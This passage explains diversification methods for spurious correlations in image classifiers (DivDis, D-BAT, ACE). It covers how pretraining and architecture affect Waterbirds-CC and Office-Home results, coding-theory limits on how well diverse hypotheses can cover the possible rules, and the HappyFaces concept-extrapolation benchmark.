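In the second part of the Waterbirds experiment, Benoit and colleagues started the ResNet-50 from weights pretrained to classify ImageNet photographs, keeping the loss functions and architecture the same. Worst-group accuracy rose from 28.9% to 81.3% for DivDis and from 25.3% to 59.1% for D-BAT. Without pretraining, the hypotheses probably still relied largely on the background.

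The two improvements are not directly comparable, because the DivDis figure is for the better of two heads, while the D-BAT figure is always for its second network. The dataset in this test is also called Waterbirds, not Waterbirds-CC. If the training set was the original, D-BAT may again have been at a disadvantage because its first network already classified many pictures correctly.

The agreement score would not have revealed the benefit of pretraining, since it fell slightly, from 0.91 to 0.86 for DivDis and from 0.89 to 0.86 for D-BAT. Benoit and colleagues calculated all the scores with networks trained from scratch, so the scores measure fit with the bias of an untrained ResNet-50 and don't reflect the effect of ImageNet pretraining.

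The benefit may come from the dozens of bird categories in ImageNet. A network that has learned to tell these apart already has features for beaks and plumage, so a head needs only a small adjustment to use them. If so, ImageNet's labels provide some of the information that identifies the intended feature. A task whose intended feature has no counterpart in the pretraining data might benefit much less.

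Pretraining without labels can also create such a bias. Atanov and colleagues repeated their search for labellings with features from SimCLR, a method that trains a network without labels to give similar features to altered copies of the same image, including copies with changed colours. The search then found fewer labellings based on colour and more that resembled object classes, such as vehicles against various backgrounds. Developers therefore influence which rules a network will learn later by choosing which alterations it should ignore. Atanov and colleagues warn that an alteration can also remove useful information. For example, training a network to ignore rotation would be a mistake if the task depends on the angle of view.

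### A comparison of ten networks

Benoit and colleagues next compared ten combinations of architecture and pretraining, six with a ResNet-50 and four with a vision transformer, ViT-B/16. Two started from random weights and eight from ImageNet pretraining. The supervised and "robust" versions learned from ImageNet's labels, and the robust one was also trained to resist small pixel changes designed to fool it. The remaining five used no labels. MAE learns to fill in hidden patches of an image, while SwAV, SimCLRv2, MoCo-v2 and DINO learn to represent altered copies of an image similarly.

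The table gives worst-group accuracy for Waterbirds-CC and average accuracy for Office-Home, in percent. The D-BAT columns show results for the second network, and the DivDis columns show results for the better of the two heads.

| Network and pretraining | Waterbirds-CC: ERM | D-BAT | DivDis | Office-Home: ERM | D-BAT | DivDis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, none | 8.6 | 15.0 | 25.0 | 10.4 | 9.5 | 7.0 |
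| ViT, none | 13.5 | 8.6 | 7.8 | 5.1 | 8.1 | 9.4 |
| ResNet-50, SwAV | 7.0 | 22.6 | 20.4 | 20.6 | 21.3 | 23.1 |
| ResNet-50, SimCLRv2 | 9.2 | 15.4 | 22.5 | 43.9 | 46.1 | 39.6 |
| ResNet-50, MoCo-v2 | 35.6 | 36.1 | 49.4 | 25.2 | 27.1 | 28.3 |
| ViT, MAE | 11.9 | 55.5 | 38.9 | 61.2 | 61.9 | 47.9 |
| ViT, DINO | 9.2 | 47.6 | 11.2 | 55.5 | 61.6 | 10.3 |
| ResNet-50, robust | 20.9 | 49.7 | 47.1 | 53.6 | 55.5 | 51.4 |
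| ResNet-50, supervised | 30.1 | 67.7 | 70.5 | 58.3 | 58.2 | 55.9 |
| ViT, supervised | 33.1 | 57.2 | 22.7 | 75.9 | 79.2 | 70.7 |

On Waterbirds-CC, the supervised ResNet-50 did best with both methods, beating the next-best network by about 10 points with D-BAT and 21 with DivDis. On Office-Home, the supervised ViT did best, by 17 and 15 points respectively. A developer who picked the best network on one dataset would have had a clearly worse one for the other. Only four of the 20 diversification results on Waterbirds-CC are above 50%.

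On Office-Home, most of the benefit of a better network came without diversification. Replacing the supervised ResNet-50 with the supervised ViT raised ERM's accuracy by about 18 points, whereas D-BAT improved on ERM by three points with the ViT and not at all with the ResNet-50. DivDis did worse than ERM with seven of the ten networks.

ERM failed with every network on Waterbirds-CC, which left much more room for a diversity loss to help, but its effect depended on the network. The two supervised networks were nearly equal under ERM, at 30.1% and 33.1%, but DivDis raised the ResNet-50 to 70.5% and lowered the ViT to 22.7%. MoCo-v2 had the best ERM result and gained almost nothing from D-BAT, while the MAE network rose from 11.9% to 55.5%. A network's ERM performance therefore poorly predicts its performance with a diversity loss.

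ImageNet accuracy does not reliably predict how well a network will work with diversification either. The MAE network had the highest ImageNet accuracy of those compared, but it trailed the best network in every diversification test by 12 to 32 points. The DINO network ranked third on ImageNet and failed with DivDis on both datasets. Benoit and colleagues say that finding a good network for a particular dataset and method may require a resource-intensive search. That search would also need labelled examples from the new data, or some other way to measure success.

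The training settings may account for part of the spread. Benoit and colleagues tuned the weight of the diversity loss for each network and, for D-BAT, the length of training, but they used the same optimiser and learning rate throughout. Under ERM, the SwAV network reached only 20.6% on Office-Home, compared with 58.3% for the same architecture with supervised pretraining, perhaps because the shared learning rate suited the SwAV network badly. The supervised ResNet-50 had an advantage because the original DivDis and D-BAT experiments used supervised pretraining, and the methods' default settings may fit it best.

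Smaller details of the set-up also matter. DivDis achieved 70.5% with the supervised ResNet-50, 12 points below Lee and colleagues' original result. Benoit and colleagues both changed the dataset version and switched off the random image alterations, so the separate effects are unknown. The choice of head does not explain the lower figure, because Benoit and colleagues always took the better head, whereas Lee and colleagues had to select one.

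### Unlabelled data that suit one architecture

The best architecture may also depend on the unlabelled data. D-BAT trains its second network to disagree with the first on that data, and the first follows whichever rule its architecture learns most readily. If two architectures learn different rules first, their second networks will be trained to reject different rules, so the same unlabelled data may help one and mislead the other. Benoit and colleagues constructed an experiment in which this happens.

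Atanov and colleagues ran their search separately for each architecture and found some labellings that an MLP learns more readily than a ResNet-18 does, and others for which the opposite holds. On human labellings alone, the two architectures had seemed to have similar biases, with a correlation of 0.8 between their agreement scores. When they included the labellings discovered with ResNet-18, the correlation fell to 0.17.

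The construction has five steps.

1. Divide the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups. Aeroplanes, cars, birds, cats and deer form one class, and dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks form the other. This is the true labelling $h^*$.
2. Choose two discovered labellings, $h_{\text{MLP}}$ and $h_{\text{RN}}$, that satisfy
$$\text{AS}_{\text{MLP}}(h_{\text{MLP}}) > \text{AS}_{\text{MLP}}(h_{\text{RN}}), \qquad \text{AS}_{\text{RN}}(h_{\text{RN}}) > \text{AS}_{\text{RN}}(h_{\text{MLP}})$$
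where the subscript on AS names the architecture used to measure the score. Both must also have higher scores than $h^*$, so that the networks learn them in preference to the truth.
3. Keep as training data only the images on which all three labellings agree, about 12,000 in total. Each labelling then fits the training set perfectly.
4. Train an ordinary MLP and an ordinary ResNet-18 on these images. Outside the training set, replace the labels in $h_{\text{MLP}}$ and $h_{\text{RN}}$ with the predictions of the corresponding network. This brings each labelling closer to what its architecture actually learns.
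5. Select about 24,000 of the other images as unlabelled data. In set A, $h_{\text{MLP}}$ is always wrong and $h_{\text{RN}}$ is right half the time. In set B, the two are reversed.

The table shows the combinations of labels that each set contains.

| Images | True labelling | MLP labelling | ResNet labelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Training | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Unlabelled, set A | 0 | 1 | 0 |
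| Unlabelled, set A | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Unlabelled, set A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Unlabelled, set A | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Unlabelled, set B | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Unlabelled, set B | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Unlabelled, set B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Unlabelled, set B | 1 | 1 | 0 |

When an MLP is trained with D-BAT on set A, the first network learns the MLP labelling, which is wrong on every unlabelled image. A second network that disagrees with it on every unlabelled image is therefore always right. The spurious ratio is 0, the value that suits D-BAT. When a ResNet-18 is trained on the same data, the first network learns the ResNet labelling, which is right on half the unlabelled images. The spurious ratio is then 0.5, and a second network that always disagrees with the first is also right only half the time. On set B, the ratio is 0.5 for the MLP and 0 for the ResNet-18.

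The accuracies measured on held-out images from the same distribution as the unlabelled data closely match this prediction. Benoit and colleagues repeated the experiment with a vision transformer instead of the MLP.

| Pair of architectures | Labelling that is always wrong on the unlabelled data | MLP or ViT | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP and ResNet-18 | MLP labelling (set A) | 89.2% | 56.7% |
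| MLP and ResNet-18 | ResNet labelling (set B) | 55.4% | 77.0% |
| ViT and ResNet-18 | ViT labelling | 76.4% | 58.1% |
| ViT and ResNet-18 | ResNet labelling | 68.1% | 79.0% |

In both pairs, which architecture did better depended on the unlabelled data, although the training data and the true labelling stayed the same. When Benoit and colleagues moved gradually from set A to set B, the MLP's accuracy fell steadily and the ResNet's rose.

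The effect was weaker for the vision transformer (ViT), which still reached 68.1% on the data that should have misled it. This may be because its first network followed the ViT labelling less closely than the MLP followed the MLP labelling. Contradicting that first network would then still have been right more than half the time.

The high accuracy in the favourable cases is also partly due to how the experiment was constructed. On set A, reversing the first MLP's answers gives almost entirely correct labels for 24,000 images, twice the size of the labelled training set, and the second MLP in effect trains on those labels too. Its test images come from the same distribution, so its 89.2% accuracy is weak evidence of how well it would do on CIFAR-10 images in general.

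This experiment shows that the best choice of architecture can depend on the unlabelled data, but not how often it does in practice. Benoit and colleagues compare their procedure to an adversarial attack. They chose the labellings for their effect on particular architectures, adjusted them to fit better, and selected images to produce the extreme ratios of 0 and 0.5. Natural data would rarely be arranged this way. The experiment also covers only D-BAT. Benoit and colleagues expect DivDis to behave similarly, but its heads train simultaneously, so there is no fixed first hypothesis to design the data around.

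The comparison of ten networks doesn't show how common the effect is. The best network differed between Waterbirds-CC and Office-Home, but those datasets differ in their labelled images, number of classes and type of cue as well as in their unlabelled data. To measure the dependence under ordinary conditions, an experiment would have to keep the labelled data fixed and compare several networks on several natural collections of unlabelled images.

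Developers should choose the network and the unlabelled data together, because collecting new unlabelled data may change which network works best, and replacing the network can change the spurious ratio of data already collected.

### Newer networks

The ten networks in the comparison all use methods from 2021 or earlier. Several more recent studies tested other pretrained networks on Waterbirds without DivDis or D-BAT, which gives some idea of how much the starting point has changed.

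*$A^2$* (2026) reports results for four sizes of DINOv2, a successor to DINO. Without a diversity loss, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 72.7% with 21 million parameters to 92.8% with 1.1 billion. Size was not the only influence, since the large DINOv2 transformer reached 89.3% while a large OpenCLIP transformer, which learned from images paired with text, reached 69.2%. A developer can now choose a good pretrained network and get results on Waterbirds that once seemed to require a special training method. This may not extend to other cues, since Sarridis and colleagues found no relation between model size and worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars.

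Under a complete correlation, *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) obtained worst-group accuracies between 90.6% and 95.6% with six networks, three sizes each of CLIP and SigLIP 2. DivDis varied far more across the ten older networks, from 7.8% to 70.5%. But the 2026 method is designed to make features insensitive to backgrounds, so unlike DivDis and D-BAT, it relies on knowing what the spurious cue is.

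The choice between convolutional networks and transformers may matter less than their pretraining. *Spurious Privacy Leakage in Neural Networks* (2025) compared both kinds of network, at 20 to 30 million parameters and with various forms of pretraining. The best convolutional network and the best transformer did not differ significantly in worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds. But that comparison used no diversity loss, and networks that perform similarly without one can still differ when it is added. With DivDis, the two supervised networks on Waterbirds-CC differed by almost 48 points.

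A larger test of the diversity losses themselves was not encouraging. *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* applied both losses to the thousand classes of ImageNet, using a transformer pretrained on a much larger version of that dataset. Only the last two layers were trained, and the unlabelled images came from ImageNet-R, which shows ImageNet objects in other styles, such as drawings. Each method trained five hypotheses. On lightly corrupted photographs, the five gave an average of 1.04 different answers per image, which means they agreed on almost every image.

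Even the best of the five brought little benefit. On ImageNet-R, its accuracy was 40.8% with DivDis and 44.3% with D-BAT's loss, compared with 44.7% for a single ordinary model. On heavily corrupted photographs, both methods were nearly two points better than the single model. Freezing most of the network probably limited how much the hypotheses could differ, and a thousand classes make disagreement less informative. The test also had no planted cue, so it is unclear whether there was a substantially better rule to find.

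Other approaches to diversity have also had trouble scaling. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) sought a general method for learning more varied features without data from the test distribution. The method failed on larger image networks, although a related method succeeded on them. The assumptions behind both methods did not hold for language modelling.

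## Why more hypotheses do not remove the failures

If two hypotheses do not include the intended rule, an obvious remedy is to train more. Pagliardini and colleagues hope that an ensemble whose members are as far apart as possible will cover the whole set $\mathcal{H}_t$ of rules that fit the training data. Distance here means the share of OOD inputs on which two rules give different labels. Coverage within a distance δ means that every rule in the set has at least one of the K hypotheses that close to it:

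$$\max_{h \in \mathcal{H}_t}\ \min_{i \le K}\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{ood}}(h, h_i) \le \delta$$

If the true rule fits the training data, it belongs to $\mathcal{H}_t$, so the best of the K hypotheses is wrong on at most a fraction δ of the OOD data. Lee and colleagues also want the trained hypotheses to cover the near-optimal set as fully as possible.

A diversity loss does not directly enforce coverage, which requires every possible rule to be close to at least one hypothesis. The loss pushes the hypotheses away from one another, but a few hypotheses can be far apart while most rules remain far from all of them.

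### Cases in which more hypotheses help

The best evidence for coverage comes from Lee and colleagues' two-dimensional task, in which "left or right" and "up or down" both fit the labelled points. They trained DivDis with 20 linear heads, which together spanned the straight boundaries that fit the labels, including the diagonal one that ERM learns.

This set is easy to cover because a straight boundary through the centre of the square has only one free parameter, its angle, and every angle from 0° to 90° fits the labels. Twenty boundaries spaced evenly over that range are less than 5° apart, so any other boundary in the range differs from the nearest of the twenty on at most about 2% of the square. With only five evenly spaced boundaries, the difference would still be at most about 8%.

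Each additional parameter multiplies the number of hypotheses needed. With 20 values for each angle, two angles require 400 hypotheses and ten angles require about ten trillion. The networks in the image experiments have millions of parameters.

More heads also helped on the collages, where each of four small images predicts the label by itself. The unlabelled collages combined the four images at random. The table gives the best accuracy any head achieved on each image, next to Lee and colleagues' upper bound. Random guessing gives 50% accuracy.

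| | Digits | House numbers | Clothing | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DivDis, 2 heads | 98.1% | 66.5% | 62.5% | 51.5% |
| DivDis, 4 heads | 99.4% | 75.1% | 66.1% | 53.4% |
| Upper bound | 99.7% | 89.7% | 77.4% | 68.7% |

Two heads cannot specialise in four images, so some improvement from adding heads was to be expected. But even with one head per image, no head learned much about the photographs. Having as many hypotheses as cues evidently does not ensure that each cue gets its own hypothesis.

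In Lee and colleagues' implementation of the gradient method from *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, going from 8 to 16 models also raised accuracy, from 70.0% to 86.3% on house numbers and from 50.9% to 60.8% on photographs. In the originally published results, however, the same increase lowered accuracy on house numbers from 82.1% to 72.1%.

### Counting the possible labellings

Benoit and colleagues estimate that coverage might take exponentially many hypotheses, because a flexible network can label $n$ unlabelled inputs with $q$ classes in any of $q^n$ ways. With the 65 classes of Office-Home, ten pictures allow more than $10^{18}$ labellings.

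Coverage worked in the toy task mainly because the heads had to be linear, which left far fewer possible labellings. Suppose 100 unlabelled points lie in the two quadrants where the rules conflict. As a straight boundary turns from 0° to 90°, it passes the points one at a time, so it can produce only 101 labellings. An unrestricted classifier could produce about $10^{30}$.

Allowing some errors reduces the number of hypotheses needed, but not by enough. Suppose a developer wants at least one hypothesis to be 90% accurate on 100 pictures with two classes, whatever the true labels are. Each hypothesis meets this standard only for labellings that differ from its own on at most ten pictures. There are about $2 \times 10^{13}$ of these, so covering all $10^{30}$ possible labellings takes at least $6 \times 10^{16}$ hypotheses. Guaranteeing 60% accuracy takes at least 36 hypotheses for 100 pictures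 and more than seven billion for 1,000.

Two hypotheses, a rule and its exact inverse, are enough to guarantee that at least one is right on at least half the pictures, but 50% accuracy is no better than guessing.

### Diverse hypotheses that are all wrong

Benoit and colleagues prove that even a large and diverse set may do no better than guessing. Let $a(h_i, h_j)$ be the share of $n$ unlabelled inputs on which two hypotheses give the same label. Their Proposition 2 states that, with two classes and any true labelling $h^*$, there are $K = 2n - 1$ hypotheses such that

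$$a(h_i, h_j) \le \tfrac{1}{2} \ \text{ for every pair } i \ne j, \qquad \max_i a(h_i, h^*) \le \tfrac{1}{2}$$

The second condition is that no hypothesis is more than 50% accurate. Ideal hypotheses from both methods stay within the limit of one half on agreement, since two D-BAT hypotheses never agree and two DivDis hypotheses agree half the time.

The proof borrows from coding theory, which designs sets of strings, called codewords, that are far enough apart for a receiver to correct transmission errors. We can write each hypothesis as a string of $n$ zeros and ones, its labels for the $n$ inputs. The Hamming distance $d$ between two strings is the number of positions where they differ, so the agreement between two hypotheses is $1 - d/n$. The Hadamard code contains $2n$ codewords of length $n$, and any two of them differ in at least $n/2$ positions.

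For $n = 4$, one can build the code in three steps.

1. Start with the two strings 00 and 01.
2. Write each string twice in a row, which gives 0000 and 0101. Then write each string followed by its inverse, which gives 0011 and 0110.
3. Add the inverse of each of these four strings.

Let 0000 be the true labelling of four pictures. A 1 in any other codeword then marks a mistake.

| Codeword | Correct pictures | Accuracy | Exact inverse |
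|---|---|---|---|
| 0000 (truth) | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 100% | 1111 |
| 0101 | 1, 3 | 50% | 1010 |
| 0011 | 1, 2 | 50% | 1100 |
| 0110 | 1, 4 | 50% | 1001 |
| 1010 | 2, 4 | 50% | 0101 |
| 1100 | 3, 4 | 50% | 0011 |
| 1001 | 2, 3 | 50% | 0110 |
| 1111 | none | 0% | 0000 |

Removing the true hypothesis leaves $2 \times 4 - 1 = 7$ others. They form 21 pairs, of which 18 agree on two pictures and 3 never agree. All seven therefore satisfy the diversity condition, and none is right more than half the time.

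The same construction works for any true labelling. If the true labelling is 0110, flipping the second and third digits of every codeword turns 0000 into 0110. The distances stay the same, because flipping a digit in two codewords doesn't change whether they differ in that position.

Benoit and colleagues extend the result to $q$ classes when $q$ is prime and $n$ is a power of $q$. In that case, $qn - 1$ hypotheses can agree pairwise on at most $1/q$ of the inputs and each have an accuracy of at most $1/q$. With three classes and nine pictures, for example, there can be 26 diverse hypotheses, none of which is right on more than three pictures. The extension does not cover Office-Home, which has 65 classes, because 65 is not prime.

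### How far the proposition reaches

Proposition 2 is false for some $n$. Its proof needs a Hadamard code of length $n$, and beyond $n = 2$ such a code can exist only if $n$ is a multiple of four. With three pictures, the proposition would require five hypotheses, every two of which differ on at least two pictures, but at most four such hypotheses exist. This matters little in practice, since adding or removing a few pictures usually gives a suitable $n$.

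The proposition also shows only that bad sets exist, and training may not find one. Benoit and colleagues' measurements suggest that trained hypotheses follow consistent patterns, whereas the codewords are unrelated to the pictures' content. The proposition therefore rules out a guarantee based on diversity alone, but it does not predict how well DivDis or D-BAT will do.

Diverse sets with no accurate hypothesis are not rare. If 1,999 hypotheses labelled 1,000 pictures at random, most pairs would agree on about half the pictures, and the best hypothesis would be right on only about 55%. That small advantage over chance would be luck and would disappear on new pictures.

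A further weakness is that the full set always contains the exact inverse of the truth, 1111 in the example. A developer who labelled a few pictures would find that this hypothesis is wrong every time, and could reverse its answers to get the true rule. But the argument holds without this hypothesis, because the $2n - 2$ that remain are each right on exactly half the pictures. A few labels would show that these are no better than guessing, but reversing one would not help.

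A smaller set of hypotheses satisfies the DivDis loss perfectly. Suppose the true labels of four pictures are 0110. The hypotheses 0101 and 0011 each give both labels equally often, and each of the four label pairs occurs once, so their mutual information is zero. Both are right on two of the four pictures. For longer codes, the same method gives $n - 2$ balanced hypotheses that are pairwise independent and 50% accurate. With 1,024 unlabelled pictures, that is 1,022 hypotheses, far more than any DivDis experiment described here used.

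### The limit on disagreement with two classes

With only two labels available, three hypotheses cannot all disagree about the same input, because at least two of them must give the same label. Suppose $m$ of K hypotheses choose class 1 for an input. The number of pairs that agree is

$$\binom{m}{2} + \binom{K-m}{2}$$

The number of agreeing pairs is smallest when the hypotheses split as evenly as possible. Dividing this minimum by the total number of pairs gives the lowest possible average agreement, which is $(K-2)/(2(K-1))$ for even K and $(K-1)/(2K)$ for odd K.

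| K | Most even split | Agreeing pairs | Lowest average agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 and 1 | 0 of 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 and 2 | 1 of 3 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 2 and 2 | 2 of 6 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 2 and 3 | 4 of 10 | 0.40 |
| 7 | 3 and 4 | 9 of 21 | 0.43 |
| 64 | 32 and 32 | 992 of 2,016 | 0.49 |

As K grows, the lowest possible average agreement approaches one half, which is also the average agreement of hypotheses that label balanced classes at random. Average disagreement therefore becomes less useful for distinguishing a carefully diversified set from a random one. The seven hypotheses in the Hadamard example split three to four on every picture, so they reach the lowest average agreement possible for K = 7 even though none of them is useful.

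The limit affects D-BAT from the third model onwards. Suppose the first two models give an input opposite labels with full confidence, and let $p$ be the probability that the third model gives class 1. The average of its two agreement losses is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\big(p(1-p)\big)$$

This is smallest at $p = 0.5$, where it equals 0.69. When the first two models disagree on an input, the loss therefore pushes the third to give both labels equal probability, which provides no information about which label is right. When the first two agree, the loss pushes the third towards the opposite label, which helps only if both earlier models are wrong.

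Suppose the first model labels cows and camels by background and the second labels them by the animal itself. When the animal stands on its usual background, both models are right, so a third model that contradicts them there will be wrong. This does no harm if a developer can still select the second model, but it shows why later models need not be better than earlier ones.

This limit affects DivDis differently, because its heads only have to agree about half the time, and many heads can meet that requirement at once. The limit is also much weaker with more classes. With the 65 classes of Office-Home, up to 65 hypotheses can each give the same picture a different label.

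### Experiments with two to five hypotheses

Covering every possible labelling is a much more ambitious aim than D-BAT requires. Pagliardini and colleagues also describe the more modest aim of finding the best hypothesis among the few simplest. If the intended rule is the third simplest, training a third or fourth hypothesis might find it. Experiments with small K can test this idea, but there may be many simple rules. Atanov and colleagues' search found 32 very different labellings of CIFAR-10 that a ResNet-18 learns readily.

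Benoit and colleagues tested whether more hypotheses could compensate for a less suitable network. For each method and dataset, they took the second-best of the ten networks they had compared and increased K from 2 to 5. The D-BAT rows in the table show the accuracy of the newest model at each K, and the DivDis rows show the accuracy of the best head. The last column gives the best network's accuracy with only two hypotheses. Accuracies for Waterbirds-CC are worst-group accuracies.

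| Dataset, method and network | K = 2 | K = 3 | K = 4 | K = 5 | Best network, K = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds-CC, D-BAT, supervised ViT | 57.1% | 45.0% | 45.5% | 44.5% | 67.7% |
| Waterbirds-CC, DivDis, MoCo-v2 | 49.4% | 51.7% | 49.6% | 48.4% | 70.5% |
| Office-Home, D-BAT, MAE | 61.9% | 62.6% | 60.8% | 61.7% | 79.2% |
| Office-Home, DivDis, supervised ResNet-50 | 55.9% | 54.6% | 53.6% | 53.1% | 70.7% |

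On Waterbirds-CC, D-BAT's third, fourth and fifth models scored between 44% and 46%, about 12 points below the second. This was still above the 33.1% that the same network reached with ERM, so they had not simply relearned the first model's rule. But a perfect selection method would pick the second model every time, so the three additional models brought no benefit.

The largest gain in the table is 2.3 points, from adding a third DivDis head on Waterbirds-CC. That is well within the variation between runs, which was about ten points for two heads and six for three. On Office-Home, D-BAT's best model improved by 0.7 points, while DivDis lost 2.8 points between two heads and five. The gap to the best network ranged from 11 to 21 points, much larger than any of these changes.

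The lack of improvement is notable because the results always assume that the best hypothesis is selected. Adding a model in D-BAT can never lower the best result, since earlier models stay fixed. But adding a head in DivDis can lower it, because all the heads train a shared feature extractor and a new head can make the existing ones worse.

The limit on disagreement may help explain why D-BAT's later models deteriorated on Waterbirds-CC, which has two classes, but not on Office-Home, which has 65. Alternatively, the diversity loss may have had little effect on Office-Home, where the second model was only 0.7 points better than the first.

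Benoit and colleagues also varied the number of hypotheses, K, on MNIST-CIFAR while changing the spurious ratio. Adding hypotheses did not make up for a ratio poorly suited to the method, and no number of hypotheses could do so at a ratio of 1.

These results suggest that adding a few hypotheses will not usually find the intended rule. They do not test coverage of all possible labellings, which would take far more than five hypotheses. They also come from only four combinations of dataset and method, each with a single network. On the collages, going from two heads to four did help, perhaps because the collages contain four distinct cues that the unlabelled data separate.

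### Why DivDis got worse with 64 heads

Extra DivDis heads add little compute, so Benoit and colleagues also trained up to 64 heads on Waterbirds-CC, using a supervised ResNet-50, the network that had worked best with two heads. The worst-group accuracy of the best head fell as the number of heads increased. They did not run the same test with D-BAT because training that many separate networks would have taken too much compute.

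Their preliminary explanation is that training no longer minimises the diversity loss well once K exceeds about eight, because the loss is an average over all pairs of heads. With 64 heads there are 2,016 pairs. If two heads are identical and all other pairs are independent, the average hardly changes, so minimising the loss does little to separate those two.

The objective that Benoit and colleagues use also weakens the pressure on each head. It sums the classification losses but averages the diversity losses. Each head belongs to K − 1 pairs, so the total weight of the diversity terms that involve it is

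$$(K-1) \times \frac{2\alpha}{K(K-1)} = \frac{2\alpha}{K}$$

This weight is α with two heads and α/32 with 64, while the weight of each head's classification loss stays the same. As the pressure to differ weakens, the heads behave more like an ordinary ensemble, whose members tend to learn the same simple rule.

Multiplying α by 32 would restore the total weight on each head, but any single pair would still have only 1/63 of the weight it has with two heads. Benoit and colleagues suggest replacing the average with another function, such as the maximum. The loss would then depend on the most similar pair, so two identical heads would incur the full penalty however many others there were. But each training step would separate only that pair, which could slow training.

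Averaging over pairs does not always cause this failure. Lee and colleagues do it too, and the 20 linear heads in the toy task still spread out. But those heads could differ only in how they placed a straight line, which makes them much easier to separate than heads on top of a deep network.

If the explanation is right, the decline at 64 heads is a failure of optimisation, in which the heads end up less different than the loss was designed to make them. Proposition 2 describes a failure of coverage, in which the hypotheses differ as much as required but none of them is the true rule. A better way of combining the pairs could fix the optimisation but not the coverage. Measuring how serious the coverage problem is in practice would require training many heads, confirming that the diversity loss is low, and checking whether any head is accurate.

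### D-BAT's results with larger ensembles

Pagliardini and colleagues report more favourable results for ensembles of up to five networks. D-BAT did better than ordinary ensembles of the same size on both the original Waterbirds and Office-Home. The difference was clearer on Waterbirds, where the background matches the bird in 95% of training pictures. On Office-Home, D-BAT still did better when the unlabelled pictures came from the art style and the test pictures were real-world photographs.

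With two networks, the combined accuracy on Waterbirds was 87.5% for D-BAT and 85.8% for ERM. The better D-BAT network reached 88.7% by itself, so combining it with the other lowered accuracy slightly. On Office-Home with the art pictures, the combined accuracy was 54.5% for D-BAT and 53.9% for ERM.

These results are compatible with those of Benoit and colleagues. Pagliardini and colleagues tested whether an ensemble trained to disagree makes better combined predictions than an ordinary ensemble of the same size, while Benoit and colleagues tested whether a larger set contains a better single hypothesis. Combining several networks can improve accuracy by averaging out their separate mistakes, even if none of the later networks is better than the second.

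The two studies also used different metrics and datasets. Pagliardini and colleagues measured average accuracy on the original Waterbirds, while Benoit and colleagues measured worst-group accuracy on the harder Waterbirds-CC.

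## Methods that choose where hypotheses should disagree

DivDis and D-BAT apply their diversity loss to all the unlabelled data, including inputs where the spurious rule is right. Suppose 15 of 100 unlabelled pictures show a cow on sand or a camel on grass. The background rule and the animal rule disagree on those 15 and give the same, correct label to the other 85. With balanced classes, the DivDis loss is lowest at 50 disagreements and the D-BAT loss at 100. Both losses therefore push a second hypothesis towards wrong answers on pictures where the background matches the animal.

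Two later methods require disagreement on only some examples. ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation), which Daniels and colleagues published in September 2025, selects the unlabelled inputs on which its hypotheses already differ most. SED (Scalable Ensemble Diversification), from 2024, needs no separate unlabelled data and concentrates disagreement on training examples that are hard for its models. Both methods rely on a guess about where the rules conflict, because no labels mark those examples.

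### Concept extrapolation and the HappyFaces benchmark

ACE grew out of work on a broader problem, which Stuart Armstrong, one of its developers, describes in the AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*. The features behind a concept or goal can stop occurring together in a new situation. Armstrong calls this model splintering, and he calls extending the concept to the new situation concept extrapolation. For example, physicists still had a concept of energy after relativity, though not exactly the same one.

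Armstrong also explains why unlabelled data matter. Suppose each training image shows two zeros or two ones, one above the other. People see two features, the upper digit and the lower digit, but every curve of every digit also predicts the label. Unlabelled images of a zero above a one make it useful to separate the upper digit from the lower digit. Images that recombine the left and right halves of digits would make it useful to separate other features.

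In 2022 Armstrong's company, Aligned AI, released an image benchmark called HappyFaces. In its labelled set, every smiling face has the word "HAPPY" written on it and all the other faces have "SAD". The unlabelled set contains all four combinations of expression and word. An algorithm has to produce one classifier for the expression and another for the word, and its score is their average accuracy over the four combinations. An algorithm that learns only the word scores 75%, because it is always right about the word and right about the expression half the time.

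The benchmark rewards methods that need few conflicting images. Aligned AI's own method, unpublished at the time, reached 92.5% when 10% of the unlabelled images were conflicting, a spurious ratio of 0.9. DivDis is suited to a much lower ratio of 0.5.

One reader who discussed the release thought the task was closer to clustering than to OOD generalisation. An algorithm could sort the unlabelled images into four clusters and use the labelled images to recognise two of them. The only two ways to give the other two clusters opposite labels are the word rule and the expression rule. The same reader added that if clustering did badly, two classifiers might not be enough to prepare for every way in which correlated features can stop agreeing. Armstrong concedes in the interview that choosing two is a human judgement about which features matter.

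Another objection was that contestants could use prior knowledge to crop the images and separate the faces from the words. One reader considered this cheating on a benchmark but good engineering in a product. Aligned AI replied that the task was a toy model for software that would help engineers notice such conflicts in deployed systems. Another suggestion was to remove the mismatched pictures from Waterbirds, which would make an equally hard but more natural test. Lee and colleagues' Waterbirds-CC leaves these pictures out, and Daniels and colleagues later used it to test ACE.

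In an early demonstration, Leask, Armstrong and Gorman used photographs of tanks on bright days and forests on dark ones. An ordinary classifier relied on brightness, while their method also produced a hypothesis that recognised tanks. They suggested showing a person the two images on which the hypotheses disagreed most. When a reader asked how the method worked, the developers deferred the details to a later paper.

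### How ACE selects inputs

The version of ACE that Daniels and colleagues tested trains two heads on a shared network. Both heads learn the labelled data in the usual way. On an unlabelled picture, they can conflict in two ways, with the first head predicting "cow" and the second "camel", or the reverse. ACE estimates the probability of each conflict by multiplying the probabilities the two heads assign to those labels. The table gives an invented example.

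| Unlabelled picture | Head 1, probability of cow | Head 2, probability of cow | First cow, second camel | First camel, second cow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.095 | 0.045 |
| Camel on sand | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.045 | 0.095 |
| Cow on sand | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.135 | 0.385 |
| Camel on grass | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.385 | 0.135 |

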